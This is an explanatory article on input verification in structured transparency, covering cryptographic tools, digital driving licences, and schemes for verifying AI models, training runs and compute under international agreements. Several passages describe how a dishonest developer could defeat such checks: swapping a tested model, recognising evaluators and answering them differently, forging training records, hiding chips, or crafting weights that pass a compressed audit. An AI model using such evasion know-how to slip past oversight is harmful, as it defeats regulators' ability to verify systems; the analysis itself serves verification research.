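# Input Verification in Structured Transparency: Proving Where Data Comes From Without Revealing It

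## What input verification is and how it works

Input verification lets a recipient check that information comes from a stated source, or has a stated attribute, even when the recipient cannot see the information itself. It is one of the five components of structured transparency, a framework for controlling who can learn what from shared information and what they can then do with it. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues set out the framework in 2020.

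People ordinarily judge whether data are genuine by inspecting them, which they cannot do when the data are hidden. A police officer who stops a driver, for example, reads the whole licence and checks that the photograph, layout and printing agree with one another and with the driver. *Structured Transparency Continued*, an OpenMined lesson for newcomers to the framework, calls this agreement internal consistency. A determined forger can imitate it, and checking it requires the driver to reveal much more than the officer needs to know. The officer needs only a yes-or-no answer, but would not accept a card that said only "yes" because it would contain nothing to check the answer against.

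Data scientists face the same problem. OpenMined imagines 635 data owners who all offer paid access to breast cancer records that the customer may not look at. Perhaps 40 of them are well-known hospitals, which can prove who they are and have a reputation to lose. For the other 595, OpenMined tentatively suggests that early customers train a model on the hidden records, test it against a dataset they already trust, and publish signed reviews for later customers. This works only if some early customers have such a dataset.

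*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) defines input verification as the ability of a recipient to verify that information comes from a trusted entity, and of a sender to contribute information so that others can verifiably tie the output to that sender. The verified attribute may also be narrower than the source, such as that an event happened within a certain range of dates.

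The paper traces the need for input verification to a few recurring problems. In the bundling problem, someone cannot share one fact without revealing others they would rather keep private. A barman who checks a customer's age on an identity card also sees an address, a height and an eye colour, but a birth date cut out of the card would not prove anything. In the edit problem, whoever stores a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way to tell. In the paper's example, someone receiving an AI model that has passed an audit wants to know that nobody has modified it since. An independent inspector could deal with both problems, but the inspector would see everything, and somebody would have to oversee the inspector.

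The other four components are input privacy (others can process data without seeing them), output privacy (nobody can infer the data from the result), output verification (the agreed computation ran correctly) and flow governance (who may change the rules). Bluemke and colleagues compare the five components to parts of posting a letter, where the letter is the data and sending it is the computation. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter provides output privacy. The signature at the bottom provides input verification. An unbroken wax seal provides output verification because it shows that nothing happened to the letter on the way, and a safe with a combination lock represents flow governance. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* groups input privacy with input verification as guarantees about what goes into a flow. In theory the two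 conflict, and the tools below exist largely to prevent that.

### The tools and what each one proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, whoever computes it, and changing one letter or pixel gives a completely different one. A recipient who already has the right hash from a reliable source can therefore check that a file is identical to the one that produced that hash. The hash doesn't show who made the file. The recipient also needs the file itself to recompute the hash, so a hash alone does little to verify data that must stay hidden.

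A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file m, the signer computes its hash H(m) and combines it with the secret key to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against H(m). A valid signature proves that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this file, but not who that holder is. To establish whose key it is, browsers rely on certificates, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to, say, google.com. The padlock in a browser's address bar depends on this system, which OpenMined presents as one of the most remarkable input verification technologies ever deployed.

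A signature is no longer valid once the signed data change. This helps detect tampering, but it is a problem when the change is a legitimate computation. If a hospital signs a thousand records and a researcher publishes their average, the hospital's signature does not apply to the average.

A commitment fixes a value m without showing it. The prover picks a long random number r, publishes the hash c = H(r, m), and keeps both r and m secret. Later the prover can open the commitment by revealing r and m, and the verifier recomputes the hash. If it matches c, this proves that m is the value the prover fixed when publishing c. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can work out m from c, and binding, so that the prover cannot find a second pair r′, m′ that gives the same c.

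With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover never has to open anything. The prover and verifier agree on a test C that takes public information x and a secret w. The prover then convinces the verifier that it knows a w for which C(x, w) is true, without revealing anything else about w. For age, x might be a published commitment and today's date, and the test would check that w opens the commitment and that the date of birth inside is at least eighteen years ago. The same approach solves the problem with the average, because the test can include both the hospital's signatures and the arithmetic.

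To verify an input, a zero-knowledge proof has to tie the secret to something outside the prover's control, usually a third party's signature or a commitment made before the prover had a reason to cheat. Without that tie, a test that only requires a birth date more than eighteen years ago can be passed by anyone who makes one up.

OpenMined lists a related technique, encrypted computation with active security, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read, using a protocol that guards against cheating participants. The usual example is an election where every voter can check that the final tally includes their vote, though OpenMined says this would be extremely challenging in a real national vote.

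The remaining tool, the secure enclave, relies on hardware. It is an isolated part of a machine, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read what is inside. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code and signs it with a key rooted in the chip. This signed statement, called a remote attestation, proves that a genuine enclave from this manufacturer is running the program with that hash. The attestation covers data only if the program also hashes the file it reads and includes the result in the signed statement. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has broken into the chip, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the verifier has to trust the mathematics and whoever wrote the test.

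### The driving licence, worked through

Take a licence with five attributes: surname, address, birth date, vehicle classes and portrait. For each attribute the licensing authority picks a fresh random number, called a salt, and computes

d = H(salt, name of attribute, value of attribute).

The authority signs the list of five hashes and gives the holder the signed list along with the five salts and values. Each hash is a commitment to one value, and the signature covers all five hashes.

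Suppose a parcel office needs to check the holder's address. The holder sends the signed list and reveals one item by sending the salt, the word "address" and the address itself. The office recomputes the hash, finds it in the list, and checks the authority's signature on the list. This verifies that the authority that owns the key put this address on this licence. The office sees only hashes of the other four attributes and cannot read the attributes from them. The check does not show that the address is correct, since the authority may have had the wrong one on file.

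*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out this procedure as an internet standard for signed data in general. ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for mobile driving licences, also uses hashing for selective disclosure, according to Pomcor's *Overview of ISO/IEC 18013-5* (2023).

Without a salt, hashing a birth date doesn't hide it, because a century contains only about 36,500 possible dates and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits per salt, which makes guessing infeasible, and require a new salt for every attribute so that revealing one doesn't help anyone guess the others. They also require the issuer to shuffle the hashes, since their order could hint at what they contain. Where the mere presence of an attribute would reveal something, as with a membership number that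 only members have, they advise adding decoy hashes that correspond to no attribute.

Anyone who receives the signed list and an opened attribute could also copy them and present them elsewhere as their own. To prevent this, the standard allows the issuer to include the holder's public key in the signed part. At each presentation, the holder signs a message containing a fresh number from the verifier, the verifier's name and a hash of what the holder is presenting. The signature shows that the holder's key is present, but not that the right person is holding the phone. Zeuthen, Willden and Mayrhofer (2020), in *Privacy-preserving features in the Mobile Driving License*, point out that under the first version of the mobile licence standard, the verifier still compares a face with a portrait by eye, as with a plastic card. They describe a bartender who needs to know only whether the customer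 is over 21, but a careful bartender will also want the portrait.

Simple hashing can't prove that someone is old enough to drink without revealing their birth date. The holder of the licence above can either open the hashed birth date, which tells the bartender the exact date, or keep it closed, which tells the bartender nothing about age because hashing doesn't preserve the order of dates. There are two ways to solve this problem.

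The authority can calculate in advance whether a person has reached a given age and sign the answer as a separate attribute. In the sample German identity card that Fett and colleagues work through, the fictional Erika Mustermann, born on 12 August 1963, has separately salted entries for being at least 12, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65, all true except the last. She can reveal the entry for 18 and keep her birth date hidden. This takes little computation and is easy to check, but it only works for questions the issuer anticipated, so a shop with an age limit of 25 couldn't rely on these entries.

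Alternatively, the holder can give a zero-knowledge proof that the birth date in the signed list is early enough. This works for any age threshold and needs no extra attribute from the issuer.

In practice designers combine the two because salted-hash credentials can be linked across uses. Such a credential shows the same signature and hashes every time, so two shops that compare records can tell that they served the same customer, even if she revealed none of the hashed values to either. Issuing credentials in batches and using each one only once prevents this, but a shop and the issuer can still link her transactions by comparing records. Fett and colleagues state that this limit applies to every salted-hash scheme, including mobile driving licences.

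ageverification.dev's *ANNEX B*, part of the specification for the European Union's age verification app, therefore puts a zero-knowledge proof on top of a signed yes-or-no attribute, as an experimental feature. The user's app proves four things about a credential that the website never sees: the provider's signature on it is valid, the age attribute is true, the app can sign a fresh number with the key inside the credential, and the credential is still in date. The website learns that the visitor is over the limit and cannot link one visit to the next. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat, in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, describe how they optimised such proofs for the signature and hash algorithms that issuers already use, so that existing credentials work without anyone reissuing them.

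In 2020 Trask and his co-authors called input verification perhaps the most promising and least used of the technical tools for structured transparency. They considered it robust, fast and proven at scale for simple messages, as opposed to computations, and blamed its low uptake on a lack of awareness and of usable engineering tools. Their judgement about uptake is now out of date for proofs of age. Google released its zero-knowledge code to the public in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) urged member states to roll out the age verification app quickly, and the trade publication Biometric Update reports that each member state must offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

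### Verifying an AI model

An AI model is also a file, often one its owner will not show. Suppose a company lets an outside researcher test its model remotely, and the researcher gets a safety score. Input verification checks the claim that the tested model is version X, while output verification checks the claim that the score came from running test Y on it. Bluemke and colleagues make the same distinction. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The company could run the researcher's test faithfully on a specially prepared, better-behaved model, or it could use the right model and secretly alter the test code.

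To prove the model's version, the company can publish a commitment to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and later show that the tested file matches the commitment. Proving the score requires evidence about the test run, from either a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave. Without that evidence, the company could commit to one model and test another.

The boundary between input and output verification depends on which information flow is being considered. For deployed products, Bluemke and colleagues classify the assurance that a prediction comes from the expected model as output verification. The model was what was being examined in the audit, whereas in a product it is part of the system that turns a user's question into an answer. They also count watermarks in AI-generated text or images as input verification, along with the standards that the Coalition for Content Provenance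 and Authenticity is developing to certify the source and history of media, since both let a reader check where content came from.

Their 2023 paper proposes several uses for AI governance, describing each in about a paragraph without a detailed protocol. The simplest is proving to researchers which version of a model they evaluated, and a hash and a signature provide most of what this requires.

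A trusted registry of models, audits and findings would extend this to customers. Someone building an educational app on top of a language model could check that the version they are using has passed an audit for interacting with children. But developers update models often, and changing a single weight produces a new hash, so a registry that identifies models by hash would treat a model as unaudited after any change, whether a trivial adjustment or a complete retraining. Bluemke and colleagues want a network that allows quick audits after small changes, and such a registry would need one.

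They also suggest that organisations could pool reports of AI accidents, each with proof that it comes from, for example, a verified employee of a particular institution, but without the employee's name. Their motivating case is Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Unverified screenshots of its odd behaviour filled Twitter, and some were doctored. OpenMined describes the kind of key needed for such reports, which lets a person prove they belong to a group, such as the doctors in a town, without showing which member they are.

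When employees report on their employer, the choice of verification tool could decide whether they are safe. Suppose the employer issued staff credentials as salted hashes. If the body collecting the reports gave one to the employer, voluntarily or under legal pressure, the employer could match the signature to the person. A zero-knowledge proof that the employee holds a valid staff credential would prevent that match, but the report's contents could still identify the employee if only a few people saw what it describes.

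## What analysis shows about its limits and its use for AI compute

The anonymous staff credential and the private age check both depend on the claim that technical tools can provide a lot of privacy and verification at once, "largely eliminating" the trade-off that a plastic licence imposes. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) made this claim when the framework was new. It observed that privacy normally "exists in tension with verification", because whoever checks information usually has to see it.

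For the licence they are right, but only because a clerk at the licensing authority has already looked at the driver's documents. The cryptography lets thousands of parcel offices and bars reuse that inspection. Diplomas and payslips work the same way. Training data and model weights mostly don't, because no outside office examines them before the company signs them, and the company also gains from a false claim. Whether input verification is needed depends partly on motive. In an example about smart electricity meters, Trask and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary because nobody involved had a reason to corrupt the data.

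### What a valid proof leaves open

A signature proves who vouched for a file but not that the file is correct, so a hospital can sign a mislabelled scan. In OpenMined's example of 635 owners of hidden breast cancer records, customers can rely on the reputations of the 40 well-known hospitals, but the other 595 owners depend on signed reviews. A reviewer can attach cryptographic proof of the accuracy their model reached, later customers can co-sign the review, and the price should rise as endorsements accumulate. A customer who does not know a reviewer looks for a chain of acquaintances between them, like LinkedIn's second-degree connections, and treats a reviewer without one as probably fake. OpenMined calls this futuristic and says people cannot create trust from nothing but can spread small amounts of it through a community.

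Such reviews would quickly expose an owner whose "records" were random numbers. They would be less likely to catch an owner who repackaged a public dataset, because a model trained on it would perform well and earn good reviews. An owner could also collect reviews on good data and then swap in something worse, unless each review included a hash of the dataset it covered. Reviews measure usefulness, which may be enough for a customer who only wants to train a model, but a regulator couldn't use them to check whether the patients exist or consented.

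AI audits face the same swapping problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of how governments could check on each other's AI projects, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed hashing a model's weights and code inside a secure enclave during evaluation and again in deployment, so that an inspector can compare the hashes. They considered this solved in principle and one to four years from being ready.

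Any later change breaks the match, as it would in a registry of audited models, and developers often modify a model between the outside evaluation and the release. Scher and Thiergart propose a secure version history, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by a small number of changes. But even a small change can be harmful, since brief fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Evaluators could also repeat their tests on the public product to see whether it behaves the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their prompts or internet addresses and answer them differently.

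Signatures also stop being reliable evidence once anyone other than the key holder can produce them, which matters for records that have to last for decades. A large enough quantum computer could forge the most widely used kinds of signature. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards designed to withstand such machines in August 2024, but they don't protect records already signed under older standards.

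An archive can protect old signatures by renewing them. It hashes the file together with its original signature, and a timestamping service signs that hash and the date using a newer algorithm. If someone later breaks the old algorithm, their forgeries will lack the early timestamp. But the archive has to renew the signatures before anyone breaks the old algorithm, and it will get no warning if whoever breaks it keeps that secret.

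Valid signatures also don't show that the records are complete. Trask and colleagues suggest that credit agencies could take signed financial records directly from consumers, since any tampering would invalidate the signature. But a consumer could forward eleven monthly statements and leave out the one with a missed payment, and every signature would still be valid. The lender can catch this if the bank numbers its statements, because the consumer then doesn't control the total. The lender would still miss a second account at a bank it has never heard of.

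AI developers could leave out training runs in the same way. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) encourages companies to publish hashes of the records of their large training runs, but notes that this would not prove they hadn't trained other models in secret. His main proposal therefore starts from the specialised chips that developers use to train large models, which inspectors can count.

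### Shavit's proposal for AI chips

Shavit wants governments to be able to confirm that nobody has used a large number of chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The rules might limit total computation or forbid certain training data. He assumes a developer would cheat only if it could still appear to comply.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the weights. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, collects evidence of what those weights are. At random moments it briefly freezes the chip, copies the weights to the developer's own storage, and records a hash of them in a log that only the firmware can write to. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could load innocent weights just beforehand. The log doesn't reveal the weights, but it commits the developer to whatever was on the chip at that moment.

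The developer also keeps a training record and gives the verifier hashes of it. The record contains the code and settings, the data in training order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). The settings, data order and random seed almost completely determine the weights, so it should be very hard to find a different honest-looking record that leads to the same logged numbers.

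The verifier tests the record by repeating the training steps between two neighbouring checkpoints, starting from the earlier one. The segment passes if the distance ‖W − W′‖ between the recorded result W and the recomputed result W′ is below a small tolerance ε. The tolerance is necessary because hardware noise makes results differ even when the steps are repeated faithfully. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier checks a random sample of segments.

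Suppose the developer has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the verifier makes k independent checks. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and all k miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of segments are falsified, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work as well on a million segments as on ten thousand.

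Small frauds are much harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, a verifier making 300 checks has about a 26% chance of finding one, and would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. This matters for rules with no tolerance, such as a ban on any training data of a certain kind. The study by Baker and colleagues covers a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation.

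The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If half of the fakes pass, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 95% to about 78%, and if the developer knows a way of faking segments that always works, extra checks don't help. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool it. Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the true record and might use more computation on a forgery than it used for the training. He leaves a provably secure method to future work.

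In the meantime, Shavit suggests some ways to make forgery harder. Developers could log a hash of their data and settings at the start, before anyone knows which weights the chip will record. They could also be required to generate the starting weights from a known random number generator, which would stop them passing off one long run as several short ones. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to the data in advance when a model learns from data produced during training, as in some reinforcement learning. That is a bigger gap now than in 2023, because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

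Someone also has to check that the logs have not been falsified. A capable state with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat its firmware, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Inspectors would therefore visit a random sample of chips, match the serial numbers, read the logged hashes and look for tampering. He calculates how many visits would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if each chip logs its weights every ten days on average. An owner of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip for data centres, would need about 24,300 visits a year if the rules cover runs as small as the one that produced GPT-3. The number falls to 771 if the rules cover only runs about thirty times larger or more, because these occupy far more chips or occupy them for longer. Using fewer chips for a longer time lowers the chance of detection by less than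 5%.

Shavit estimated that checking for runs of about 10^25 operations would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that there are now 20.2 million chips, which would double the workload if those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

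### Recomputing secret data

Recomputation brings back the trade-off between privacy and verification because nobody can rerun training from a hash. The verifier's machines need the actual data, settings and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to share them, but Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of weights.

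He proposes a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the developer supplies the data. The cluster checks whether the data match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only "passed" or "failed". It can then check whether the developer followed the rules, for instance by testing the finished model.

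Baker and colleagues consider how two governments that distrust each other could share such a cluster. The verifier would provide the machines and protect them from tampering. The developer's side would control the room around them, block radio signals and stop anyone from leaving with a storage device. A pass or fail result carries so little information that even a rigged test could leak almost nothing. The developer's privacy would depend on physical security as much as on cryptography. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", since a government might regard its AI code as one of its most sensitive secrets.

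They find more promise, at least in the near term, in a method that needs no access to code or data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a small group can answer users' text questions with little connection to other chips. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre has divided its chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. Those chips could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. However, the limit might also rule out legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make it useless.

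### Chips outside the log

This sampling covers only chips that keep a log, so the 95% figure does not apply to runs on unlogged chips. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and Shavit doubted that governments could upgrade or even find them all. His scheme would also have to exempt some newer chips, because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

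Baker and colleagues divide verification in two. Inspectors must check that declared uses of chips are accurate and within the rules, which hashes and recomputation can help them do. They must also check that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. In known data centres, inspectors could use sensors to measure how much power the chips draw and compare it with what the declared work should need. The comparison will be rough because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared at 10^25 operations might therefore take 1.5 × 10^25, and a developer could hide forbidden work in the difference.

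Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend six overlapping layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance on its own. The layers also protect one another. For example, a state that tampers with chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. AI projects can involve hundreds of people, and Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models. This protection would weaken if AI did more of the engineers' work.

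The two studies judge the readiness of the main mechanisms as follows.

| Mechanism | What it would show | Scher and Thiergart: feasibility and time needed | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical inspection | Where the declared chips are | High, under 1 year | Chips already sold are a challenge |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | High, under 1 year | Relatively simple, but effectiveness unclear |
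| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot join a large training run | High, under 1 year | Not rated |
| Re-running declared work | That the declared training took place | Medium, 1–5 years | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs trusted clusters |
| Secure processor or network tap beside each chip | What the chip is doing | Medium, 2–5 years | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |

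Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024 and assumed governments strongly committed to an agreement. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, without substantial advances in research, cheats could probably get around the chip, network and sensor layers. They are especially doubtful about security features inside AI chips, where a design flaw may be impossible to fix after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

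Proposals for agreements tend to use the simpler methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work well, because one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

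Chips already in circulation are a harder problem. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of its total of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s by its large cooling plant, although that figure comes from a single study. The cooling equipment of a data centre a tenth that size looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owners are actively hiding them.

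How much that matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. At the full speed that Shavit assumes, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^27 in a little over three years, though real training runs are slower. Four of the eight proposals would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed the strictest limit within days. It would be a much smaller threat to a limit of 10^27, but governments would have to keep lowering that limit as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model.

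## What prototypes have measured on models and training data

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working system that compares the hash of the evaluated model with the hash of the deployed one, as Scher and Thiergart had proposed. They ran it on rented cloud machines and measured the cost. The system is for parties that don't trust one another. The model's provider won't show anyone its weights, and the auditor won't show the provider its test questions because the provider could train on them. Customers want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit.

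### How an attestable audit works

Every step runs in a fresh enclave that starts from a published software image, which anyone can rebuild and hash. The enclave creates a key pair and includes the public key in its remote attestation. The provider checks the attestation, then encrypts the model so only this enclave can read it.

The preparation step is for models too large for the enclave that will run the audit. An enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). It hashes the original and compressed versions, signs a statement linking the two hashes, and publishes the statement in a public log.

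In the audit step, the provider uploads the compressed model and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, both encrypted. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the test in a sandbox so neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall score.

In the serving step, another enclave fetches the earlier statements from the log and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the hash is wrong, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise a customer can send an encrypted prompt and get back an answer with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

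The hashes of the model and the test files verify inputs. A regulator who agreed on the test files with the auditor beforehand can confirm that the enclave used exactly those files, and a customer can confirm that the model being served is the one in the log. The signed links verify outputs by showing that compressing the original produced the smaller model, that running the test on that model produced the score, and that the served model produced the answer.

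The pseudocode for the audit step omits one of these links. It has the hardware sign the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. Someone who controlled the network could replace the score without invalidating the signature. This is probably a slip, since the paper's text describes a signature that also covers the score, but anyone building the system would need to correct it.

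### What the audit cost

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to run Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on four processor cores without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

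| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that gap comes from running the model on a processor instead of a GPU. The enclave's protection slowed the model by only about 10%. The price roughly doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine, with some of its cores left for the host system.

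The difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. The compressed model lost some marks because the scoring program could not read its replies, and it got 57.4% of the readable ones right. With 500 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The compressed model gave 12 toxic replies and the 16-bit one gave 13, far too few to tell whether compression made the model more or less safe.

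Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, which they call "a valid approximation". The signed link between the two hashes proves that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but not that they behave alike. A regulator would have to test that separately for each kind of behaviour the audit covers. A dishonest provider might look for weights that misbehave at full precision but pass the audit once compressed.

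Enclaves that include GPUs could remove the high overhead and much of the need for compression. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times, but more recent measurements are much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on the same machine with the protection on and off. On Nvidia's B200 chips, well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering prompts and 10–13% in training. A model with 229 billion parameters, spread over four chips, lost about 1.5%.

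Poorly configured systems lost 30–40% of their performance. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encrypting the channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test program that sent about 180 commands for every step of text generation, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) found a throughput overhead of 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on an older H200 chip, falling to 35.0% as the chip handled more requests at once. A fixed overhead per command would produce this pattern, so the two studies may differ mostly in how they set up the software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low overheads. They also left out the time to start an enclave and check its attestation, and assumed the enclave was secure.

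That security still depends on the hardware's maker. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can rely on whichever maker they trust. But the provider would then have to load its weights into an enclave on each maker's hardware, and a breach of any enclave would expose the weights.

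### Proving claims about training data

An audit of this kind identifies the model but not the data it learned from. The most direct way to prove what data was used is a zero-knowledge proof of every training step, which is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proving time of 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image-recognition network with ten million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

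Three recent prototypes avoid this overhead in different ways. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) trains the model inside an enclave and has the hardware sign a record of the inputs and outputs. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to link a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving any training steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step and reruns a random sample of them.

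| | What the evidence supports | What the verifier must trust | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | A stated program produced this model from the dataset with this hash | Intel and Nvidia hardware, with no physical tampering | 124 million parameters (full training), 8 billion (fine-tuning) | About 6% more time for training, at most 2.3% for fine-tuning |
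| Namazi and colleagues | The provider has a signed dataset description and has committed to certain weight changes | The authority that signs datasets, and the cryptography | 8 billion (fine-tuning) | 0.8–1.5 seconds or 122 seconds per proof (the figures conflict) |
| Liu and Sharma | The recorded steps produced this model, and a given text is or isn't in the record | That the trainer cannot forge the checking program | 2 billion (full training) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

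### Hashing data as the enclave reads them

Large training sets don't fit in an enclave's memory, so they stay on a disk that the developer controls. The developer could swap records after an initial hash of the whole set, so Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the enclave reads it.

Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which ignores order. The enclave hashes each record d together with its position in the dataset to get a large number, then multiplies these numbers:

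h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q,

where q is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order. Including the position catches a developer who supplies record 7 when the program asked for record 12.

Hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record for any program. That added little to the time needed to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which took 43 milliseconds per record. Calculating simple statistics about a dataset took less than 4 milliseconds per record, and hashing lengthened that job from 332 minutes to 577. A developer needs to run this job only once per dataset. The time added by hashing doesn't include the enclave's own overhead, because the comparison runs were also inside an enclave.

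The assumption about physical tampering is weak when developers train in their own data centres, where they can open the machines. The prototype also used a single GPU, whereas the largest models are trained on many thousands. Chantasantitam and colleagues think separate machines could each prove their share of the data and combine the hashes, but they leave this to future work. The hash only identifies the dataset, so somebody still has to vouch for its contents.

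### Linking a model to a signed dataset

Namazi and colleagues consider a hospital that wants a medical chatbot to use only a model trained on approved records. The hospital signs a description of the dataset, which includes a hash covering all the records. The company that runs the chatbot fine-tunes a model on these records and commits to the change in its weights, ΔW = W − W₀, where W₀ are the original weights and W the new ones.

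With each answer, the company sends a zero-knowledge proof that the hospital signed the hidden description and that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights. The proof also covers a short fingerprint of ΔW, which the company computes using random-looking numbers derived from its commitments to the description and signature. A hash ties the proof to one question and answer.

None of these checks covers the training itself. A company could obtain the hospital's signed dataset, train on something else, calculate ΔW from the resulting model and pass every check. Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. But their formal security proof defines forgery only as using a dataset description that the authority never signed, so it supports the claim that the company has the approved data, but not that it trained the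 model on them.

The proof also doesn't show that the committed model produced the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding separate proofs of training and of the model's answers, which would close both gaps but bring back the heavy computation they set out to avoid.

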